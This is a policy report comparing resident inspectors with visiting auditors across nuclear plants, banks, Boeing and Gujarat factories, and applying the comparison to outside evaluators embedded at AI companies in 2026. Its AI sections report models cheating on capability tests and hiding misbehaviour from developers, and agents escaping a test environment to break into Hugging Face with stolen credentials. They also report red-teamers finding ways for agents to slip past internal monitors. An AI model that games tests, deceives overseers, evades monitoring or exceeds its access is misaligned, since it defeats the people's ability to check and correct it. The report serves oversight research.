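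The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which is stronger evidence because the economists assigned the payment arrangement at random. Without random assignment, suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from others in other ways, and might run better factories. The result on training fits Davis-Besse, since an untrained team will miss things however it is paid.

The finding on repeat visits bears most directly on resident inspectors but is the hardest to interpret. Factories may fix what an auditor finds, so a second visit should turn up less whoever conducts it. The useful comparison is between a returning auditor and a newcomer at a similar point in a factory's history. Even then, a returning auditor may record less out of goodwill, because they believe the factory is sound, or because they have agreed with the managers to overlook a small problem. Unlike the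 Gujarat study, this study had no back-checks, so it measures what auditors recorded, not what was wrong in the factories.

If a few days' contact a year can create goodwill, that would be worrying for resident inspectors, who are on site every day. Familiarity also has benefits that a count of violations can miss, since a newcomer may record many small violations and overlook the important one. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors must learn a client's books, and suggest that in complex settings auditors might stay with a firm for longer than a year. Rotation limits familiarity, but it did little for honesty in Gujarat, where a three-year limit applied throughout and each new auditor still depended on the plant for the fee.

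### What a desk at the plant would not change

If each plant in Gujarat had hired its own full-time auditor, that auditor would have seen discharges that someone visiting three days a year would miss, but would also have had more reason to leave them out of the report. An audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client cost it a small part of its income, while a resident auditor employed by one plant would stand to lose all of it.

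A company can pay for its own inspection without controlling the inspector. The NRC charges nuclear plants for inspection hours, but the owners cannot choose the inspector, negotiate the fee or hire someone else after a bad report. Factories in Gujarat could do all three with their auditors until the experiment changed this. The same powers matter when AI companies pay outside evaluators.

Boeing's delegated inspectors are in some respects closer to the imaginary resident in Gujarat than to an NRC resident. They work in the factory, know the people and the aircraft, and can inspect a plane as soon as it is ready, but they work for the company they check. In July 2026 the FAA gave the final inspections back to them, so it again relied on inspectors who are always present but not independent. How well this works depends largely on how quickly the FAA acts when one of them reports pressure from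 a manager, because an inspector who has to wait 335 days for an answer may not report it again.

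## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI models largely decide who examines them, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Usually, a developer lets an outside group send a model questions and tasks over the internet shortly before its release, and the group reports what the model can do. OpenAI has supported such tests on early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) since GPT-4. In 2026 some evaluators also began working inside developers' offices. In these embedded assessments, they can use some of the company's internal systems, read its documents and question its staff.

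### What a remote test leaves out

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model and to a version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

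METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was unreliable because Sol cheated, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon came to about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, when it excluded those attempts. METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

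The review of Sol's honesty also relied on information from OpenAI. METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to hide misbehaviour. METR found these reports somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. But if a later model seemed to misbehave less, METR would not know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid being caught. METR wrote that the usual pre-release test cannot answer this question, which requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

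OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text of METR's review. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the review as "robust formal oversight".

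In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, described further gaps. Developers use models in their own research and operations, often long before release. During this internal deployment, a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended) could tamper with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

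METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of single models. The participating companies let METR try their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI, but they decided which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, like a bank examination.

### One person at Anthropic

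In March 2026 David Rein, a METR employee, completed three weeks of tests inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's staff use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, and the company monitors these agents for signs of sabotage. Rein's job was to find ways past part of that monitoring and the related security systems. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and its staff answered questions throughout.

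Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but that an agent with enough inside knowledge could evade it. Anthropic patched some of the flaws, one of them within a day. METR thought none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published assessment of sabotage risk.

Anthropic received the full 26-page report. Some of METR's staff received a redacted version, and METR published more detailed findings in May. For a time, Rein knew things about Anthropic's defences that most colleagues at METR did not. An NRC resident who is unsure how serious a problem is can take all the evidence to a supervisor in the regional office. Rein could share only part of the evidence within METR, which made it harder for METR to check Rein's judgement.

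### Six days after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity. Apollo Research argues that tests of a model's final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

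OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR did so with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. The first data had gaps, so OpenAI invited them back twice, and the work took six days in all. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The evaluators could study only what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and they had an agreed list of seven questions. Critics objected that the list left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen. The evaluators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

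The agents had produced far more text than a few people could read in six days, so the evaluators used other AI models to read it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI covered the cost, about $400,000 at its public prices. One AI-written summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The METR staff noticed, but they could not have checked every summary against the original.

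The two return visits were useful, and OpenAI deserves credit for them. But the evaluators depended on being invited, whereas the NTSB did not need Boeing's invitation to investigate the door plug.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

From 21 July to 11 August, Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misalignment. They report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI assigned them an escort and supplied their devices, which had to stay in the building.

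The evaluators found several ways an agent could have avoided or defeated the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they have not evaluated that claim. When they arrived, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors all such training for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI staff had noticed another gap before the evaluators came and fixed it during their stay. The visit may have sped up that repair, though OpenAI was already changing the system.

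OpenAI's researchers and security staff got a 61-page report. The public version appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the evaluators had left, and described the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI redacted the details of one exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, which is easy to defend because publishing instructions for defeating a monitor would be reckless. A bigger weakness is that nobody from METR or Redwood was still at OpenAI to see whether the patches worked. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the resident inspectors were still there when the contractor proposed a poor plan for fixing an auditors' finding.

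By then Rein had tested the monitoring at two rival companies within about five months. An evaluator who has seen both systems may recognise a weakness in one after seeing it in the other, which the residents at Davis-Besse could not do. Confidentiality agreements limit how much of this knowledge an evaluator can share, but the evaluator still knows where to look for weaknesses.

### The September pledges

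The Hugging Face attack made outside oversight of AI companies a public issue. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" of development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its own staff doing similar work. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators at his company "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

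The pledge left open which kind of employee's access an evaluator should have. A software engineer may see little of how the company trains its models, and after the Hugging Face attack even OpenAI's researchers could not use the model that had carried out most of the attack. Employees can also ask colleagues questions informally, a kind of access that a list of databases does not cover.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum publishes standards for outside evaluation of AI. The letter welcomed similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and set five conditions:

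- Evaluators should have full editorial control. No AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect things such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
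- The company should not retaliate, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that continues if they reach unwelcome conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the access of senior staff who assess similar risks, apart from customers' sensitive data, and should be able to speak candidly and one-to-one with relevant staff.

The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people from METR and the research group Transluce who hoped to do such work themselves. The METR and Transluce signatories had an interest in wide access, and enough experience to know what access they lacked.

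The auditors in Gujarat risked losing a client if they were strict. An AI evaluator that charges nothing may similarly fear losing its access, and with it the chance to do its main work. The letter calls for protection from retaliation but does not specify who would make a company invite a critical evaluator back.

OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord, and in November it presented its agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered this plausible but did not think the agreements met Altman's pledge. If both judgements are right, the Accord requires less than Altman promised, since pilots of limited scope are enough to satisfy its clause on assessors.

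### Three dismissals

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

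OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publish details. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

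The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI had fired them. Korbak said the company had told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

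In a joint letter on 8 October they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outside auditors' access, and said that current employees were now afraid to speak up.

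The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. The researchers have an obvious interest in their version, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. But Korbak's account fits the newspaper's first report of the accusation, and OpenAI's later statements were vaguer than that report. Whichever side is right, the dispute could discourage staff from speaking openly with evaluators, because they may not know which conversation could end their careers. Outside overseers depend on such conversations, as the DNFSB did when it investigated weapon parts.

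Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals showed the danger of the government relying on the companies. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so is not neutral. Still, METR lacked the backing of an agency with power over the AI companies, whereas an NRC resident who thinks a plant has punished someone for talking to inspectors can report it to the NRC.

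OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and signed a new agreement with it in November. The researchers were more accurate about access, because OpenAI's November terms restrict which employees some assessors may talk to. It is not known whether the dismissals were related to that rule.

### Anthropic gives METR wider access

By 16 October, Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access to its internal systems, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published within about two weeks of each other, give some idea of the difference.

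Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers said its comments led only to small changes and did not alter their conclusions.

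On 5 November METR published a review of a different section, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

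METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had used Anthropic's data, and Anthropic did not prevent it from disagreeing in public. The related assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the wider access may not be the only reason the second was more critical. But the reviewers in the lighter review could not have produced the same evidence, because they had seen little beyond the company's own argument.

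### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. It also published protocols on topics including dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

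Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test four of the company's claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the group had already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent such scheming. This should help the team start quickly, but the team may have to judge methods that Apollo helped to test. The study of factory audits found fewer recorded violations when an auditor had been to the same factory before.

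METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. The two also have a preliminary agreement for another test of the monitoring system, which would let METR check whether the patches from the summer still work.

Transluce is to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. The six-week review was due to start in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail. Transluce can request more access during the review, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.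 Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some lessons. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that does commercial work for OpenAI would have trouble meeting the Forum's first condition.

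The table sets the agreements beside Altman's pledge and the Forum's conditions. A dash marks a term that is unclear.

| | Pledge and Forum | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" (Altman); that of senior staff assessing similar risks (Forum) | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts | Internal workings of models |
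| Duration | None set | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Payment | Must not depend on findings (Forum) | – | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Redaction | Time-limited, on narrow grounds (Forum) | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Use of staff conversations | Candid and one-to-one (Forum) | Approved staff; Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | – | – | – |
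| Publication | Findings and evidence (Forum) | Two reports | – | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Some lessons as work proceeds |

Transluce said that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. The most important restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. It will have access to at least one such model, and the Hugging Face attack came mostly from an internal model. If Transluce finds something similar, the board committee will hear of it, but Transluce won't be able to tell the public. Banning every result about those models goes well beyond OpenAI's reasonable interest in keeping an unreleased model's abilities from its competitors.

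Under Apollo Research's rule on conversations, asking OpenAI to confirm an employee's statement can correct errors, since the employee may be mistaken or may describe one team's habit as company policy. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not know whether the missing information was trivial or the main reason for concern.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

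Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the Slack messages that OpenAI's staff send each other.

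The other cases suggest access to Slack matters. An inspector who read Boeing's electronic tracker might have asked about the door plug in time. Slack would be a richer source, since people also use it to mention problems they have not yet decided to report. It would also contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI would give up more by granting full access than Boeing would have by opening its tracker.

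OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to more employees and had a way of getting official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they would get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". No regulator required OpenAI to make these arrangements, and Mowshowitz considers all four organisations credible choices.

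Both sides have a point, because the November access is detailed in some areas but narrow overall. Apollo's team can study training records that no remote tester would see, but it cannot investigate a concern as freely as an employee with good contacts could. OpenAI's reply explains why a first pilot might be limited, but not why Altman promised more two months earlier, when there were no standards either. Transluce and OpenAI say they intend to arrange a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

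Like the Gujarat factories with their auditors, OpenAI also chose its assessors, negotiated their terms and can decide whether to have them back. Transluce's refusal of payment removes one reason to be lenient, but OpenAI can still decide not to have it back. The right to publish a list of refused requests offers some protection, since a long list would make OpenAI look bad. The DNFSB has a similar right, but it reports refusals to Congress, which can change the law.

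### What was in place by December 2026

By early December, Anthropic had given METR employee-level access, and METR had published one high-access assessment of Anthropic's work. OpenAI had hosted METR and Redwood twice in the summer, and its four pilots were in their first weeks or about to begin. Neither Apollo nor Transluce could have finished, so nobody could yet judge whether OpenAI's November terms would let them publish an unwelcome finding. The stays of known length lasted from six days to four months, while most resident inspectors stay for years.

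Musk, Nadella and Google DeepMind's Hassabis had joined the September calls for embedded evaluators, but it is unclear whether any of their companies had since admitted evaluators on comparable terms.

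## What presence catches, what audits catch and what corrupts both

How much the length of an overseer's stay matters depends largely on how long a fault lasts. The arithmetic below illustrates why, using mostly invented numbers.

### A fault that lasts ten days

Suppose the valve from the opening example stays shut for *d* days, and outside visits last *v* days and start *T* days apart. A visit overlaps the fault if it starts at any point from *v* days before the valve closes until the valve opens again. If the timing of the visits is unrelated to the fault, the chance of an overlap is therefore (*d* + *v*)/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. For a ten-day fault and one five-day visit a year, that is 15/365, or about 4 per cent.

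A resident is at the plant for about seven working days of the ten. Suppose the resident sees 5 per cent of the plant's activities each day, and so has a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing the valve. The chance of missing it on all seven days is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, so the resident catches it about 30 per cent of the time.

The 5 per cent comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. The group estimates that inspectors look at perhaps one task in 20. That is a share of all the work at a plant, so using it as a daily chance is a simplification, but the figure is not absurd. The Fulton Sun (2020) reported that each reactor site gets about 3,500 inspection hours a year from resident and visiting inspectors combined. That is roughly the working hours of two people, and a plant employs hundreds.

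The comparison overstates the auditors' chances, because 4 per cent is only the chance that they are at the plant while the valve is shut. If they also see 5 per cent of activities a day, their chance of noticing it drops to about 0.6 per cent. To match the resident, they would have to come nearly every week.

Visits can be frequent without going that far. The NRC once put routine specialist inspections at 10 to 25 per plant per year. Fifteen evenly spaced five-day visits would have a 62 per cent chance of overlapping a ten-day fault. But a specialist reviewing radiation records will probably not look at the valve.

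The resident's 30 per cent is correct only if each day brings an independent chance of finding the closed valve. If the resident takes the same route every day, seven days are no better than one and the figure falls to 5 per cent. If those seven days fall within one of the gaps in coverage that NRC policy allows, it falls to zero. A resident who reads in the logbook that someone has just repaired the pipe, and goes to check, has a much higher chance than 30 per cent.

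The auditors' 4 per cent depends on the host not knowing when they will come. Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows that a predictable schedule can distort results even without capture. Some official monitors run only every sixth day, on a published schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to measure the air over those monitors on all days, and found it significantly dirtier when they were off. The gap came from a short-term drop in pollution on monitored days, and it was widest when a city risked breaking the legal limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (2025), also concluded that intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution.

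### A fault that lasts four years

Now suppose that an engineer makes a mistake in a design calculation and it goes uncorrected for four years, long enough for four annual visits. If each visiting team has a one in four chance of picking that calculation and spotting the error, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent.

The resident works about a thousand days in those four years, but the daily routine doesn't involve the calculation. Even with a one in ten thousand chance of coming across it each day, the resident would have only about a 10 per cent chance over the four years. Extra days help little when the inspector is looking at the wrong things or lacks the training to recognise the fault.

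If the specialists visit every three years, the interval the NRC's commissioners chose for engineering inspections in 2026, the 68 per cent falls to about 31 per cent.

Real specialist inspections do find such faults. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reports that two rounds of cybersecurity inspections since 2022 identified hundreds of deficiencies at operating plants. According to GlobalSpec, a scheduled cybersecurity inspection at Davis-Besse led to a finding more serious than Green, some twenty years after the hole in the reactor's lid. King counted no White findings from team inspections, but that count covered only one procedure. The NRC defended its 2026 cuts partly by saying that several specialist areas, including security, used many hours and produced few findings. Both accounts may be right if most of the deficiencies were minor. But inspections that look for rare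 and serious flaws can be expected to produce few findings, so a low count is a weak reason to do fewer of them.

A fault can still persist for years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), the lining of a refuelling cavity at the Indian Point plant in New York had been leaking since at least 1993, and the NRC was still letting the reactor run with the leak in 2010. By then the inspectors knew about it, so more visits would not have helped.

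### Which faults suit which overseer

The cases mostly fit the arithmetic. Residents are well placed to catch conditions that last hours or weeks, such as the overcut floor at Los Alamos or the open door plug at Boeing. They can also watch the work itself, which may differ from the record, as it did with the painted-over rivets at Boeing.

Inspectors on site also hear about worries that nobody has written down. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recorded that when the NRC cut its residents' time at plants in 2020, outsiders told the agency it would lose this information. Some of the informal fixes at the weapons sites probably begin with such conversations.

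It is harder to say whether residents or auditors are better at catching slow decline. A resident who remembers last year's plant can notice that repairs are taking longer this year, but an auditor with good records might see the same trend more clearly, as in the example of the four shut valves. A resident who arrives after the decline has started may take the worse state for normal. When the last residents came to Davis-Besse, leaking flanges were already the accepted explanation for acid on the lid.

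Visiting specialists are better at finding faults in calculations, such as those in the earthquake analysis of PF-4. Outsiders who examine several organizations can also compare them. After cracks appeared at other plants, the NRC demanded the inspections that led repair workers to the hole at Davis-Besse. The 2009 stress tests ranked banks against one another. In early 2026, METR assessed several AI companies together, which let it draw a conclusion about the industry that an evaluator at a single company could not have drawn. It thought it plausible that the companies' internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission.

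Comparison and persistence can also work together. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, NRC inspectors found a fault at one reactor in 2010 and kept pressing its owner until it tested the same system on two others. Both of those systems failed. The inspectors had to suspect a common fault and then reject a series of excuses, and a team on a short visit would have found the second part difficult.

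### What newcomers notice

Visitors are also supposed to notice problems that people on site have stopped seeing. The best data on this come from restaurants. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied about 427,000 unannounced state inspections of Florida restaurants between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 27 per cent more violations than inspectors who had been there before.

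The economists rejected capture as an explanation for the fall. Fewer than 2 per cent of regular inspections led to a fine, and a separate office set the amount, so a restaurant had little to gain from winning an inspector over. One that did want to offer a bribe had every reason to do so on the first visit. This argument is stronger against bribery than against friendliness, which takes time to grow. But inspections were about six months apart on average, and most of the fall came between an inspector's first and second visits, which left little time for friendship.

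Jin and Lee favour two other explanations. Restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things, leaving other problems for the next inspector to find. Inspectors also look hardest on a first visit, and later go back to the places where they found trouble. After Jin and Lee allowed for differences in what inspectors look for, a new inspector still reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous one had on a second visit. They attribute most of this remaining gap to attention.

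Both effects should worry an agency with resident inspectors. Plant staff can learn a resident's habits, which would undermine the assumption that each day is a fresh chance. And if attention drops as quickly in a nuclear plant as in a restaurant, replacing a resident every seven or ten years will restore it only briefly. Regular visits from newcomers would do more. NRC residents are already supposed to spend at least a week a year inspecting another plant. This rule is meant to keep residents objective, but it also gives the other plant a newcomer. In 2021 nearly a third of residents missed that week because of travel restrictions, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2021* (2022).

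A second visit may find fewer violations simply because the restaurant is cleaner. Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* describes research that avoided this problem by using recalls of medical devices, which inspectors do not control. The research linked 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with 2,863 recalls. The risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher after the same investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third. The FDA may have sent experienced investigators back to troubled plants, which would exaggerate the effect. Even so, researchers who studied the agency's pandemic backlog called rotating investigators essential to guard against complacency, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

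Inspectors also differ widely in strictness. The average Florida inspection recorded 7.9 violations, and the gap between the strictest and most lenient inspectors was more than twice that, after allowing for the restaurant and the date. An earlier study that Jin and Lee cite found large differences among nuclear inspectors too. Such differences may explain why one resident inspector in 1979 reported seven times as many violations as another, which one official had seen as a possible sign of capture.

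### Four influences on capture

The Gujarat trial showed most clearly that auditors misreport when the host chooses and pays them. The host's power to pick, reward or drop the overseer seems to matter more than the source of the money. Boeing has much of that power over its delegated inspectors, and AI companies have it over their evaluators, but nuclear plants do not have it over the NRC's inspectors.

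**Length of posting.** Most rules against capture limit how long inspectors stay, but there is surprisingly little evidence that long postings cause it. One supervisor at the New York Fed saw capture within three weeks, while Department of Energy observers often stay for whole careers without reported loss of objectivity. The NRC checks whether its safeguards are carried out, which doesn't show whether they work. Its *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2022* (2023) reports that 91 of 329 qualified inspectors missed their yearly objectivity review in 2020 and only 8 of 294 missed it in 2022, but neither number shows how many had become too close to their plants.

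Secrecy probably does not cause capture, but it makes capture harder to detect. Bank examiners' notices are confidential, and the OCC used to delete drafts, so outsiders could not tell whether a finding had disappeared for a good reason. The DNFSB publishes weekly reports, which let a newspaper ask why a problem was still there a month later. Evaluators at AI companies fall somewhere between these two cases. Apollo Research is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so readers can at least learn where to be suspicious.

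**Power to act.** The more power an overseer has, the more reason the host has to influence the overseer's staff. Bankers whose bonuses depended on avoiding findings argued with examiners before the final letter. DOE had less reason to win over the DNFSB, which can only advise, and withheld documents instead. Two agencies are too few to establish a pattern, but these cases suggest that a more powerful overseer could be less likely to be ignored and more likely to be captured.

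The table sets out how eight arrangements differed in access, power and publicity, and what came of them.

| Case | Access | Power | Publicity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 1998–2002 | One or two residents, plus visiting specialists | Fines, shutdown orders | Inspection reports | Inspectors missed the corrosion; repair workers found the hole |
| Los Alamos PF-4, 2025 | Three residents for the whole laboratory; DOE auditors for 11 weeks | Advice (residents); influence within DOE (auditors) | Residents' reports within weeks; audit after ten months | Residents reported recent mishaps; auditors found errors in the earthquake analysis |
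| JPMorgan's investment office, 2008–2012 | Over 100 examiners in the bank, none in that office | Fines, orders | Confidential findings | Examiners saw risks and did not follow up; loss of at least $6.2 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2020–2023 | Nearly all records | Fines, orders, closure | Confidential findings | 31 findings still open when the bank failed |
| Boeing's Renton factory, 2023 | 76 audits in a year | Fines, control of certificates | Some proposed fines announced | Plane delivered without four bolts |
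| Gujarat, usual system | About three days a year | Regulator could close plants | Reports to the regulator | 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One evaluator for three weeks | None | Redacted findings | Several flaws found, some patched |
| OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | Two evaluators for three weeks | None | Redacted report after ten weeks | Several flaws found; no outside check of repairs so far |

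Wide access and strong powers did not guarantee a good outcome at Davis-Besse or the two banks, even though the overseers also had much of the information they needed. But these cases became known because something went wrong, so the table makes powerful overseers look worse than they probably are.

### How strong the evidence is

The two trials from Gujarat are the only randomized ones in this report. They are strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty, and reasonable evidence that extra visits alone achieve little. Neither trial included a resident inspector, and the plants were textile mills and similar factories in one Indian state.

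Natural experiments come next. In these, something other than the host's behaviour changed the amount of oversight, such as a supervisory office moving from Little Rock to Dallas, or a fixed schedule determining which examiners reviewed a bank. Zou's study also belongs here, because the monitoring calendar is unrelated to the weather. Together these studies are good evidence that supervision reduces risk and that predictable supervision invites evasion, but they provide little evidence on whether inspectors should have desks on site.

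The pandemic comes closest to a natural experiment on resident inspection. Inspectors issued about 4.4 Green findings per reactor site in 2020, fewer than in any earlier year of the programme. The figure rose to 5.2 in 2021 and, when the NRC gave priority to on-site inspection in 2022, to 6.8, about the 2019 level. This timing fits the idea that inspectors miss things when they are off site. But findings had already been falling by about 1.5 per site each year since 2015, which NRC staff attribute mainly to stricter screening. There is also no comparison group, and the totals do not show when the faults began. In 2022 an NRC working group reported broad agreement that in-person inspection works best for most purposes, though this is informed opinion.

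At the weapons sites, by contrast, the DNFSB's inspectors and engineers filed 97 per cent of their regular site reports in fiscal year 2020, but its specialists completed only 46 of 104 planned reviews, according to ExchangeMonitor. Travel restrictions evidently disrupted the reviews more than the routine reporting, though someone who saw very little in a given week may still have filed that week's report on time.

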